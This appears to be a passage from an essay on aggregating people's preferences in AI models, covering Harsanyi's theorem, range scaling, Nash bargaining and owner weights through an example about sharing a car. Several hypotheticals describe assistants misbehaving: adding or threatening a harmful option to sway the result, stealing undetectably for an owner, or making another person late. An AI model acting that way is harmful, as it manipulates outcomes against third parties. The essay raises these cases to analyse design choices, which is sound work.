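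- Invariance: the rate stays the same when people change their minds about redundant options, meaning options that everyone finds equivalent to the same lottery over the others. A friend's offer to toss a coin between X and Z is redundant. Y is not, because Ann matches it with a 60 percent chance of X and Bob with a 30 percent chance. If preferences can vary widely enough, this axiom keeps each person's weight constant, so the planner can't mark Bob down for bad taste.
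- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone symmetrically, which makes the rate 1.

A designer who wants to favour Ann can drop anonymity and still use the same scale. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Dhillon and Mertens replace separability with a weaker condition and add continuity. Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences.

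Peitler and Schlag stay closer to Arrow's framework. They separate two of its restrictions and show that no rule can satisfy both along with expected utility, strong Pareto and anonymity. They then prove two theorems, each relaxing one restriction and keeping the other.

| Rule | Where 0 and 1 lie | Restriction it keeps | Restriction it relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu-contingent utilitarianism | Each person's worst and best options on the menu | Preferences about options off the menu don't matter | Removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the rest rank |
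| Setting-contingent utilitarianism | Each person's worst and best of all possible options | Removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the rest rank | Preferences about options off the menu don't matter |

Each relaxed restriction still applies to "comparable" options. An option is comparable if each person finds it as good as some lottery over the other options. The lottery can differ from person to person, unlike with redundant options, so Y is comparable.

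Peitler and Schlag's proof shows why the weights are equal on this scale. Suppose the menu contains only X and Z, and the assistant ranks X above Z. If Ann and Bob swap preferences, anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same. But the swap has the same effect as exchanging the labels of X and Z, so the assistant should now rank Z above X. These requirements conflict unless X and Z tie. They still tie when Y is put back on the menu, because Y is comparable. On the 0 to 1 scale, X scores Ann's weight and Z scores Bob's, so the weights are equal. To show that labels don't matter in the full proof, Peitler and Schlag assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, or eight for Ann and Bob. With fewer than five options, other rules would also satisfy the axioms.

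### An option nobody would choose

Suppose the assistant's software adds a fourth option, T, which lends the car to a stranger with Bob's tools still in the boot. Ann has no car, as under Z, so T is worth 0 to her. T is worth −9 to Bob, meaning he is indifferent between X for certain and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of Z and a 10 percent chance of T. Nobody would choose T, since Z is as good for Ann and far better for Bob.

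| Option | Ann | Bob, original scale | Bob, rescaled | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant now gives Ann the car all day. With T included, Bob's differences between X, Y and Z take up a tenth of the scale, which has the same effect as an owner ratio of 10 on the original numbers. Any option that Bob puts below −0.75 and Ann puts between 0 and 1 would have changed the choice. Under the menu rule, the choice changes when T is added to the menu. Under the setting rule, T counts whenever it is possible, so Ann gets the car even on Saturdays when nobody is offering to lend it out.

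Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow made this objection in 1951 and called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory". They set the ends of each person's scale using only undominated options, those that no other option or lottery improves on for someone without harming anyone else. T then has no influence, and the assistant goes back to splitting the day. T itself still scores badly on their measure, the shortfall in average rescaled utility from the best option, which is 0.15 for X and 5.15 for T.

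This repair fails if T becomes slightly attractive to Ann. Suppose the stranger pays her enough that she values T at 1.01, just above a full day's driving. No other option gives her as much, so T is undominated and stretches Bob's scale again. X then scores 1.89 and Y scores 1.56. An assistant that generates its own options could therefore weaken Bob's claim to the car by adding one that is slightly better for Ann and terrible for him.

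A short menu has the opposite problem of inflating small stakes. With two options, everyone who has a preference scores one of them 0 and the other 1, so adding the scores only counts how many people prefer each option. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Pearce (2021) about five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Peitler and Schlag use this to show why preferences about options off the menu should matter, but it also counts against their own menu rule, which favors the first option by 4 to 1. The setting rule avoids this by including possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies. If 1,000 toys then scores 0.999 for each of the four, their gains from an extra toy add up to 0.004, while the fifth child's loss from dying is about 1.

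Head-counting works especially badly for an assistant with an owner. When Ann, the owner, and Bob disagree about two options, head-counting always produces a tie, so an owner ratio of 1.01 settles every such conflict in Ann's favour, even if she would save ten minutes and Bob would miss a flight.

One problem with a scale that covers every possible outcome is that it gives less weight to the everyday pleasures of people who dread the worst outcome more. If the worst outcome is death, the value of a day's driving depends on how large a risk of death a person would accept for it. Suppose Ann would accept a risk of 2 in a million, and Bob, who enjoys driving as much but dreads death twice as much, would accept 1 in a million. His day's driving then counts half as much as hers.

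Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu rule for bargaining and the setting rule for policymakers, who often face a series of yes-or-no decisions that should be consistent. They warn that a planner who tailors the context to each case can justify almost any choice. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions is more like the policymaker. A reasonable compromise is to fix two reference outcomes for each kind of decision before any menu appears, such as no car all day at 0 and the car all day at 1. Other outcomes can score outside that range. T then scores −9 and the assistant splits the day, whatever else is on the menu. This assumes that a day's driving matters equally to both neighbours, which no axiom above establishes.

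Instead of range, a designer can equalise the length of each person's list of preference weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for the allocation of donor hearts. It represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on features of an outcome, scales each list to length one (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and averages the lists. The result can depend on how the designer measures the features. Suppose one stakeholder gives urgency a weight of 3 and each year of life gained a weight of 4, while another cares only about years. In the averaged list, a year counts 3 times as much as a point of urgency. If the designer records life gained in months, the same procedure makes a year count about 13 times as much. The designer would have to put the features on a standard scale first, which is another choice of unit.

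### Judging how much something matters

Bob's broken leg tripled how much the car mattered to him but left his utilities for X, Y and Z the same, so we can't find the change by rescaling those numbers. Someone who knows both neighbours could judge how much more the car now matters to Bob and triple his numbers, which gives him the car all day.

Such judgements can be rough and still give the right answer. If Ann's numbers stay fixed, splitting the day wins for any multiplier on Bob's between about 0.57 and 2. Bias is a bigger danger. An assistant that reads Ann's messages all day and has seen three emails from Bob may notice only half of what the car means to him. If his leg is fine and the correct multiplier is 1, it would then use 0.5. X would score 1 and Y 0.95, so the assistant would give Ann the car.

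Karni and Weymark discuss a formal version of this approach by Raschka (2023), which starts from a ranking of differences in well-being. Such a ranking might place the difference the car makes to Ann's well-being above the difference it makes to Bob's. Harsanyi's impartial observer makes this kind of judgement by imagining life as each person, with that person's tastes.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe more structured procedures, two of which have versions in health economics. In a person trade-off, a judge gives a good outcome the value 1 and a neutral outcome the value 0. If providing a smaller benefit to n people is as good as providing the good outcome to one, the smaller benefit is worth 1/n. This method assumes that benefits add up across people, and a judge who resists adding them will give inconsistent answers. Suppose a judge thinks sparing ten people a spoiled afternoon is as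 good as sparing one person a missed flight, and sparing ten people a missed flight is as good as sparing one person a missed funeral. A spoiled afternoon is then a hundredth as bad as a missed funeral, but the same judge might say a thousandth when comparing the two directly.

A time trade-off compares amounts of time instead of numbers of people. If n years in some state are as good for a person as one year in a good state, the state is worth 1/n. People can answer for themselves, which suits an assistant. But the procedure assumes that well-being adds up over time, so it doesn't allow for getting tired of something. If Bob finds two Saturdays in the garden as good as one fishing, a garden Saturday is worth 0.5, but if he also finds ten of them only as good as three fishing, it is worth 0.3. To compare him with Ann, the designer must also assume that a good year is worth the same to both.

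Other procedures rest on other assumptions. Some writers count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. If Ann notices 20 steps between a day without the car and a day with it, and Bob notices 8, a day with the car counts 2.5 times as much for her as for him, just because she is more sensitive. Measuring hormone levels or nerve activity assumes that the same physical change does as much for one person as for another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider ranking exchanges the most general procedure. For instance, an outcome is worth half as much as the good outcome if exchanging the neutral outcome for it is as good as exchanging it for the good one. This gives a scale for one life, and putting two lives on the same scale requires a ranking like Raschka's.

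Money is the easiest unit to observe, since the assistant could ask what each neighbour would pay for the day. But a richer person will usually pay more for the same benefit, so this unit gives richer people more say.

### Bargaining from a fallback

Bargaining theory starts from the fallback, which is what each person gets if there is no agreement. John Nash's 1950 solution chooses the option or lottery with the largest product of the two people's gains over the fallback. Suppose nobody drives unless Ann and Bob agree, so the fallback is 0 for both. Y gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, X and Z give 0, and no lottery gives a larger product than Y. Tripling Bob's numbers triples every product and doesn't change the choice, so this method needs no common unit.

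The product does imply welfare weights, though. Near Y, if Ann gains a small amount a and Bob gains a small amount b, the product rises by about 0.7a + 0.6b, so the owner ratio is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their gain over the fallback. Ann gains slightly less from the split day, so her weight is slightly higher. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that maximising a weighted sum like Harsanyi's picks the point on the frontier of achievable utilities where the frontier's slope matches the weights. Ann and Bob's frontier has a corner at Y, so any owner ratio between 0.5 and 1.75 would also lead to Y.

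A different fallback can change both the result and the weights.

| What happens without an agreement | Ann's fallback | Bob's fallback | Nash solution | Implied owner ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody drives | 0 | 0 | Y | 1.17 |
| Ann can still make a short trip | 0.5 | 0 | 37.5 percent chance of X, otherwise Y | 1.75 |
| Bob can still make a short trip | 0 | 0.5 | 1 in 6 chance of Z, otherwise Y | 0.5 |
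| T, the loan to the stranger | 0 | −9 | X | 9 |

In the last row, X gives Ann a gain of 1 and Bob a gain of 9, for a product of 9, while Y gives 0.6 × 9.7 = 5.82. Bob would lose so much without an agreement that the solution gives Ann everything. An assistant that controls the booking system could produce this result by threatening T. The fallback therefore has to be something the assistant can't influence, such as the arrangement the neighbours had before Ann bought the assistant.

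A reasonable fallback also solves the earlier problem with T. Peitler and Schlag propose a bargaining version of their menu rule. It removes every option that would leave anyone worse off than the fallback, then scales each person's utility from 0 at the fallback to 1 at their best remaining option. With a fallback of 0 for both neighbours, T drops out because Bob would refuse it, even in the version where the stranger pays Ann. With T as the fallback, the totals return to 1.9 for X and 1.57 for Y.

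Peitler and Schlag prefer this rule to the Nash solution because the Nash solution's choices, like Diamond's, don't fit expected utility. If only X and Z are available and the fallback is 0 for both people, the Nash solution picks a coin toss between them over either one. Its best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each person the same share of their largest possible gain, does the same.

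Caradonna and Raines show that Harsanyi's sum, range scaling and Nash's product are all sums of utilities in a common unit. Nash's product qualifies because its logarithm is a sum, and its standard change raises everyone's gain by the same percentage. They also prove that when a group's expected-utility preferences are varied enough, every sum with a common unit takes one of these three forms or a simple combination of them. This narrows the designer's options but gives no reason to prefer one form to another.

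### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", who gets so much more utility from everything than other people do that a rule maximising total utility gives it everything. Suppose Carol gets 100 times as much well-being from a day's driving as Ann does. If the assistant compares their well-being directly, Carol gets the car every Saturday, even with an owner ratio of 50.

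Range scaling prevents this, because Carol's best option is worth 1, like everyone else's. Karni and Weymark, who also arrive at the 0 to 1 scale, acknowledge that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being. They defend this as an ethical principle, following the economist Lionel Robbins. The Nash solution has a similar effect, since gains 100 times as large get a hundredth of the weight. A time trade-off also limits Carol's claim, because a good year is worth 1 to everybody. Counting noticeable steps does not limit it if she notices 100 times as many as other people do, and measuring in money limits it only if her budget is small.

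The same limits hurt people with urgent needs. If Bob needs the car to get to dialysis and Ann wants to go to the beach, the menu rule scores both neighbours' preferred options at 1. Range scaling can even give people less influence because they have more at stake, as it did when T reduced Bob's influence over Saturday to a tenth.

A designer could let direct judgements raise a person's numbers, up to a limit of, say, five times. With an owner ratio of 2, Bob's trip to dialysis would win by 5 to 2, and Carol couldn't claim more than 5 for a day's driving. An assistant is much more likely to meet a neighbour in real need, or one who exaggerates, than a true utility monster. The limit mainly protects against exaggeration, and it will sometimes give too little weight to someone whose need really is more than five times as great.

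### What an assistant can find out

An AI system that learns what people want by watching them has no common unit for comparing their utilities. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider a system that recovers each person's rewards from their behaviour. Doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy the same but can change which policy has the highest total across people. Alamdari and colleagues can rescale the rewards so that each person's worst policy scores 0 and best scores 1. They also develop an approach that uses only rankings, scoring a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less.

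In the car example, we can treat every lottery over the options as a policy. With X, Y and Z, Ann prefers Y to 60 percent of the lotteries and Bob prefers it to 70 percent, so the scores match the original table. When we add T, X beats Y by only 1.835 to 1.831, compared with 1.9 to 1.57 under range scaling. Scores based on these shares nearly cancel T's influence, but the assistant still gives Ann the car. The scores are also hard to compute for larger problems.

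The methods need different information about Ann and Bob.

| Method | What the assistant needs | Can it get this? |
|---|---|---|
| Range scaling over the menu, or over its undominated part | Each neighbour's bets on the options | Yes, if both answer questions |
| Range scaling between fixed reference outcomes | The same bets, plus the two reference outcomes | Yes, once the designer has chosen the outcomes |
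| Range scaling over everything possible | Bets that involve remote disasters | Doubtful, since few people can weigh a risk of 1 in a million against 2 in a million |
| Time trade-off | Each neighbour's answers about their own time | Yes, but the designer must assume that a good hour is worth the same to both |
| Person trade-off or empathetic judgement | Someone's view of how the neighbours' stakes compare | Not from preferences alone |
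| Nash solution | Bets, plus the fallback | Bets yes, but the fallback may need a ruling on who is entitled to what |
| Money | Each neighbour's offer for the day | Yes |

Most of what the assistant knows will be about Ann, and Bob may never answer a question about bets. A rough guess about him is enough in this example, because splitting the day is the best choice as long as the assistant estimates his utility for the afternoon at more than 0.4.

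If Bob does answer, he can also exaggerate. If he said the car matters three times as much to him, he would get it for the whole day under direct comparison. Under range scaling, his claim would change nothing, even if he really has broken his leg.

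## The argument for equal weights

Once a designer can measure Ann's and Bob's gains in a common unit, they must decide how many units of Ann's gain should count as much as one unit of Bob's. Most people first answer one. Harsanyi and his successors have defended that answer with axioms and with a thought experiment about a judge who might turn out to be any of the people affected.

### Anonymity and the plain sum

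d’Aspremont and Mongin consider a rule that takes a utility number for each person under each option and returns a social ranking of the options. The neighbours' preferences stay fixed, but the designer may write them on any VNM scales. The rule may use nothing except the numbers, so it treats two options with the same numbers alike, even if the numbers come from different scales. In effect it ranks pairs, such as (1, 0) for X and (0.6, 0.7) for Y. Three axioms on this ranking are enough to produce the plain sum.

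- Strict Pareto: the strong Pareto rule, applied to pairs.
- Anonymity: swapping the numbers between people makes no difference, so (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6) are equally good.
- Independence: the VNM axiom of that name, with pairs in place of lotteries.

With two people, (0.6, 0.7) is as good as (0.7, 0.6) by anonymity. If we mix each of them half and half with (0.6, 0.7), the first is unchanged and the second becomes (0.65, 0.65). By independence, the two results are still equally good, so Y is as good as an option that gives each neighbour 0.65. By the same steps, X and Z are each as good as an option that gives each neighbour 0.5. By strict Pareto, 0.65 each is better than 0.5 each, so the assistant splits the day. In the same way, any pair of numbers is as good as one that gives both people its average, so the pair with the higher average is better. Ranking by the average is the same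 as ranking by the sum. With more people, the proof averages over all the ways of reassigning the numbers among them.

If we drop anonymity and add continuity, d'Aspremont and Mongin's axioms give a weighted sum in which the weights must be positive but can otherwise take any values. This sum gives the pair (1, 0) a score equal to Ann's weight and (0, 1) a score equal to Bob's. Restoring anonymity makes the two pairs equally good, so the weights must be equal.

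But this step depends on the scale we chose for each neighbour's utility. Swapping the neighbours turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) only because we assigned a full day's driving a utility of 1 for each of them. If we triple Bob's numbers, Z becomes (0, 3), and anonymity now makes it as good as a utility of 3 for Ann and 0 for Bob. The same axioms then give Bob the car all day. Anonymity therefore already treats one unit for Ann as equal to one unit for Bob.

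d’Aspremont and Mongin show how the comparison gets in. They prove that independence, applied to these pairs, is equivalent to a condition about scales. The ranking must stay the same if we multiply everyone's numbers by one positive constant, or add a separate constant to each person's numbers. Multiplying Bob's numbers alone is not on the list, so the ranking is free to depend on how large his gains are next to Ann's. They concede that a critic could call this a necessary condition for comparing gains and not a sufficient one. The critic would be right, since the axioms allow the comparison without checking it. Whether Ann's 1 matches Bob's 1 depends on the method that produced the scales, such as setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1.

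### Swapping how well off people are

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk start from well-being instead of numbers. Under their Principle of Impartiality, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. To apply it, a designer needs to judge when Ann and Bob are equally well off, but not how much either gains.

Two such judgements are enough to fix the weights. Suppose Ann without a car is as well off as Bob without one, and Ann with a car all day is as well off as Bob with one for the afternoon. Then giving Ann the day and Bob nothing produces the same two levels of well-being as giving Ann nothing and Bob the afternoon, so the two outcomes are equally good. On the original numbers, Ann's weight times 1 must equal Bob's weight times 0.7, which gives an owner ratio of 0.7. This ratio corrects for the original numbers, which understate Bob's gains by this standard,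 so it doesn't favour him. On a scale built from the two judgements, the weights are equal.

A third judgement can contradict the first two. Suppose Ann with the morning is as well off as Bob with a car for two hours, which has a utility of 0.5 for him. By the same reasoning, 0.6 times Ann's weight must equal 0.5 times Bob's, so her weight must be 0.83 times his. No weights satisfy both this condition and the earlier one. The two would agree only if Bob's utility for the two hours were 0.42, which would mean that he takes the same gambles between levels of well-being as Ann. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that this holds for everyone, though they call it incredible. Real neighbours differ in how cautious they are, so a designer can apply the principle exactly only at two reference levels and must accept small violations between them.

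### A judge who might be anyone

In 1945 the economist William Vickrey imagined someone deciding which economy to join, with an equal chance of taking each member's place. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that Vickrey's newcomer keeps their own tastes, so the argument leads to an average of everyone's utilities only if all the members have the same preferences about risk. Harsanyi's impartial observer takes on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who imagines being Bob finds a Saturday without the car as bad as Bob does.

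The observer must rank lotteries by expected utility, and must agree with Ann about what is better when imagining being Ann. The observer's utility for being Ann can therefore differ from Ann's own only in unit and zero point, so it is her utility times a positive constant, $k_{\text{Ann}}$, plus another constant, and similarly for Bob. With an even chance of being either neighbour, the observer scores an option at

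$$\tfrac12\,k_{\text{Ann}}\,u_{\text{Ann}} + \tfrac12\,k_{\text{Bob}}\,u_{\text{Bob}} + \text{a constant}.$$

This is the average utility of the two lives as the observer measures them. The halves come from the equal chances, and they cancel when we divide one weight by the other. The owner ratio is $k_{\text{Ann}}/k_{\text{Bob}}$, which the thought experiment does not determine.

Suppose Dana and Eli both take the observer's position. Each has an even chance of being Ann or Bob, and each respects the neighbours' preferences in full.

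| Observer | Being Ann | Being Bob | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0 without the car, 1 with it all day | 0.2 without the car, 0.7 with it all day | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.35 |
| Eli | 0.3 without the car, 0.7 with it all day | 0 without the car, 1 with it all day | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Dana thinks the car makes more difference to Ann's life and would give it to her for the whole day, with an owner ratio of 2, while Eli thinks it makes more difference to Bob's and would give it to him for the whole day, with an owner ratio of 0.4. Both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. Each can also describe their rule as a sum with equal weights by first building the constants into the neighbours' scales.

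The economist John Roemer makes this objection in his 2008 chapter "Harsanyi's impartial observer is not a utilitarian". Greaves quotes his conclusion that Harsanyi's mistake was "confusing a mathematical sum of VNM utilities with the substantive view of utilitarianism". According to Mongin, Weymark raises the same objection to the observer that Sen raised to the aggregation theorem, which is that the sum appears only if we choose to write people's preferences as VNM utilities. Mongin thinks a measure of how strong people's preferences are could answer this objection, but the weights would still be arbitrary.

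### Harsanyi's reply

On Harsanyi's view, Dana and Eli disagree only because they know too little psychology. In 1977 he argued that "basic psychological laws" determine how much utility a person gets from a situation, given the situation and the causes of that person's tastes. These laws are the same for every observer, so two observers who knew them would assign the same utility to being Bob without a car, and the constants would no longer be a matter of opinion. Harsanyi admitted that nobody knew such laws yet.

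Mongin replies that people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about which life they would rather have. He adapts La Fontaine's fable of a rich, worried banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker. Each might understand the other's life perfectly and want to swap, so they would rank the two lives in opposite orders. The comparisons an observer must make can also be very hard. In one of Sen's examples, the observer has to decide whether it is worse for a devout Muslim to eat pork or for a devout Hindu to eat beef.

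Harsanyi could drop the preferences and rely on the predicted amounts of satisfaction, which would be the same for every observer. Mongin accepts that this gives one formula for everybody, but notes that it doesn't make the weights equal. Relying on predicted amounts also makes the observer unnecessary, because a designer with comparable amounts for Ann and Bob could add them up. An AI system trained on a lot of human behaviour might get much closer to the psychology Harsanyi relied on than any psychologist could in 1977. It could predict what Bob would pay for the car, what he would give up for it and how long he would stay annoyed. The designer would still have to decide which of these predictions measures Bob's gain.

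Harsanyi had another reply, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take from his 1955 paper. A rational person has to act as if they assigned probabilities to uncertain events, even when there is little evidence. In the same way, Harsanyi argued, someone who meets his conditions has to act as if they could compare people's gains. This is true of any assistant with fixed weights, but it is equally true whether the assistant is built to Dana's judgement or Eli's.

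The equal chance also needs a defence. Harsanyi reasoned that an impartial judge doesn't know which person they will be, so they should treat every possibility as equally likely. Mongin objects that ignorance doesn't imply equal probabilities, and that many Bayesians accept whatever probabilities a person starts with. He proves a version of the theorem in which each observer has their own probabilities of being each person. An observer who thinks it twice as likely that they will be Ann has twice the owner ratio that they would have with equal probabilities. If Eli thought this, his ratio would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and he would split the day.

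The obvious reason to make the chances equal is that people matter equally, but this makes equality a premise, and Mongin says that the assumption then "begs the equal weights". I would put it less harshly, because equal treatment is a good moral premise. The observer makes that premise vivid but adds no support for it. With a common unit, equal treatment leads straight to the plain sum, as the proof from anonymity shows.

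### What writers on AI have made of the theorem

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that would act for all of humanity. According to the post, the obvious method is to agree on a way of normalising everyone's utility function and then add up the results, and people who dislike this method should learn to accept it. The theorem supports adding the utilities but no particular way of normalising them, so the disagreement about weights would become a disagreement about normalisation.

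In the discussion under the post, one commenter observed that many of the people able to build or pay for such an AI think they deserve more than one seven-billionth of the future. Someone replied that these people could insist on a normalisation biased in their own favour, since there is no objective way to define an unbiased one, but that there would be trouble if everybody did this.

A different commenter asked whether the proposal was about altruism or bargaining. The answer affects how persuasive anonymity is. Altruistic builders can adopt it because they already want to count everyone equally. In a bargain, the people who could shut the project down will ask whether the AI would make them worse off, and equal weights don't guarantee that it won't.

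In a reply printed in Gardels's Noema Magazine column *Human-Compatible AI*, Stuart Russell defends the unweighted sum of utilities against the complaint that no AI could fit the values of every culture. He proposes that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences. An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would then follow Chinese people's values when its action affected only them, and Americans' values when it affected only Americans. An action that affected both would require trade-offs, whoever made the decision.

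Russell is right about the first two cases, but they don't depend on equal weights. An AI that counted Americans a thousand times as heavily would still do what Chinese people wanted when nobody else was affected, because any positive weight is enough for that. The size of the weights matters only when both groups have a stake, and Russell gives no number for those cases. He says that a right to life outweighs a religious belief that demands killing, which puts an upper bound on the weight such beliefs can have. But this limits the weight of a kind of wish, not the weight of a person's welfare, so a designer would have to build it into the utilities, as with the sociopath's wishes.

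Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat Harsanyi's theorem as the main technical argument for making people's aggregate preferences the goal of alignment, and the observer argument as the case for equal weights. They object that utility theory can't provide the comparisons between people that the sum requires. They also point out that common training methods don't compute the sum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system learns from people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. When the judgements come from many people, the result is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With Ann and Bob as the voters, X, Y and Z get 2 points each. The compromise loses its advantage because rankings don't include the fact that Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.7 are both above the midpoint.

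The judgements may also measure the wrong thing. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories. Counting those answers equally is reasonable for measuring enjoyment, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto when the aim is to decide what the AI should do.

Their remaining objections concern a single AI that plans for everyone. Finding the best plan for humanity is computationally intractable, and no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner has an incentive to do so. Computation is hardly a problem with two neighbours and a car, but the incentive problem remains, because Ann may not pay for an assistant that gives her no priority.

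The negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to the sum still require comparisons between people, though not a number for each one. Under a norm against imposing unreasonable burdens on Bob, somebody must judge when Ann's gain is too small to justify his loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some of these judgements are easy, such as weighing one person's severe illness against another's inconvenience, and norms work best in such cases. It is harder to judge whether Ann's morning outweighs Bob's afternoon, and a norm for that case needs either a weight or a procedure such as taking turns.

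### Which preferences an assistant should have

Harsanyi's 1955 paper distinguishes a person's "subjective" preferences, which he later called "personal", from their "ethical" preferences, which they have when they take an impartial point of view. The table shows Ann's subjective preferences, in which she wants the car all day. Her ethical preferences put the split day first if the neighbours' numbers share a common unit. She can hold both rankings without contradiction, just as a tennis player can want to win and also want the umpire to be fair. The argument for equal weights concerns only ethical preferences, so it applies to Ann's assistant only if the assistant's objective should be ethical in this sense.

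One reason to think an assistant should weigh everyone's welfare equally is that impartial assistants wouldn't compete. d’Aspremont and Mongin note that the moral rule should in principle be the same for every individual. If Bob buys an assistant too and both assistants follow that rule with the same information, both will book the split day. If each follows its owner's personal preferences instead, each will try to reserve the whole day, and the faster one will win. If each has an even chance of winning, the race amounts to the coin toss that both neighbours liked less than the split day. The company that sells the assistants is also in a position similar to the observer's, because it writes one objective for millions of them, and the same person will be the owner in some transactions and a bystander in others.

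On the other side, Ann could have booked the car herself, and few people would expect her to do it as an impartial judge. If the assistant only saves her the trouble, its objective should be her personal preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly describe a good assistant as one that mainly serves a single person and avoids harming others. Bob's protection would then come from the norms and from Ann's own kindness. An auditor shouldn't treat an assistant built this way as a failed attempt at equal weights.

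The two answers are easier to reconcile if the observer chooses rules instead of bookings. d'Aspremont and Mongin point out that Harsanyi claimed to be a rule-utilitarian, someone who uses total utility to pick general rules rather than single acts, so the options in his theorem can be rules. Suppose owners confide less in an assistant that might side with a neighbour. If all assistants weigh everyone equally, a week of help is worth 6 to the owner and the neighbour loses nothing. If all assistants favour their owners, it is worth 10 to the owner and the neighbour loses 3. An observer with an even chance of being the owner or the neighbour expects 3 from the equal rule and 3.5 from the rule that favours owners. The observer therefore chooses assistants that favour their owners, even though the observer gives the two people equal weight. If the neighbour lost 5 instead, the observer would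 expect only 2.5 from favouring owners and would choose the equal rule.

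## Giving the owner extra weight

An assistant with an owner ratio above 1, whether 1.01 or a million, meets every condition of Harsanyi's theorem. It violates only anonymity, which the theorem doesn't assume. The theorem therefore gives a designer no reason for or against favouring Ann. That decision has to rest on how such an assistant affects other people, what buyers will accept, and what law and ethics allow.

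### What the ratio does

On the 0 to 1 scale, the neighbours split Saturday (Y) as long as the owner ratio r is between 0.5 and 1.75. Below that range Bob gets the car all day (Z), and above it Ann does (X). Each threshold is Bob's loss divided by Ann's gain. If the outcome changes from Y to X, Ann gains 0.4 and Bob loses 0.7, so the upper threshold is 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75. If it changes from Z to Y, Ann gains 0.6 and Bob loses 0.3, so the lower threshold is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

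The assistant accepts a loss to others whenever r times the owner's gain exceeds that loss. If minutes matter equally to everyone, an assistant with a ratio of 2 will delay Bob by anything less than twenty minutes to save Ann, its owner, ten. It will use ten minutes of Ann's time to do Bob a favour only if the favour saves him more than twenty. Losses to several people add up, so it would also delay nineteen strangers by a minute each to save Ann ten minutes.

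Raising the ratio from 1 to 1.7 doesn't change the decision about Saturday's car, but raising it to 1.8 does, and Bob loses his afternoon. A designer who tested a new ratio on a few familiar decisions could easily conclude that it was harmless, but over a year of errands almost any increase will change some decisions.

Even a tiny extra weight can change the assistant's choice when one person's gain exactly equals other people's losses. Suppose the assistant can move Ann ahead of ten people in a queue, each of whom takes a minute to serve. She saves ten minutes, and each of the ten waits an extra minute. If the assistant weights everyone equally, it is indifferent, but if it gives Ann 1.01 times the weight of each other person, it moves her ahead. Economists call a place in a queue a positional good, because one person can move up only if others move down. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*,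 lists positional goods among the open problems for a machine whose actions affect several people.

Money behaves in the same way if a dollar is worth the same to both neighbours. Suppose instead that a dollar is worth less to whoever has more, and that each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount to either of them. An assistant with access to both bank accounts would then move money until Ann had r times as much as Bob. Even an impartial assistant, with r = 1, needs a rule against stealing, because it would otherwise take money from Bob to equalise their wealth if he started out richer.

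### The loyal robot and the impartial robot

In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), Russell considers and rejects both extremes. The economist Robin Hanson quotes his arguments at length in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Russell imagines that Harriet owns a robot, Robbie, which attends only to her preferences. This amounts to an infinite owner ratio. If Harriet doesn't care about other people, Robbie might steal from bank accounts on her behalf. Making her liable for what Robbie does wouldn't help, because Robbie would then steal undetectably. Even if we could prevent the crimes, Robbie would find many legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense, such as cutting in line at the checkout. Russell thinks these would become intolerable on a large scale. People rarely exploit such loopholes, either because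 they understand the moral principle behind the rules or because they aren't ingenious enough to find them.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, gives another example. Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, so her assistant arranges for Ivan to be even later. Shah adds that purely loyal assistants do the most for people who care least about others, because those people's assistants have more plans to choose from. Suppose an action is worth 2 to the owner and costs a neighbour 3. If the owner cares only about herself, her assistant goes ahead. If she counts her neighbour's well-being at half her own, it still goes ahead, because the action is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to her. It holds back only if she counts his well-being at more than two thirds of her own, so the neighbour's protection depends entirely on how much she cares about him.

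Russell argues that nobody would buy an impartial robot, so nobody would build one and humanity would get no benefit. Shah calls this the "Somalia problem", because a robot that served everyone equally would go to help people in Somalia, who need it more than its owner does. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and that society may have to compensate her whenever it wants Robbie to help someone else. Tying loyalty to price has the same drawback as measuring utility in money, because richer people could buy a larger weight.

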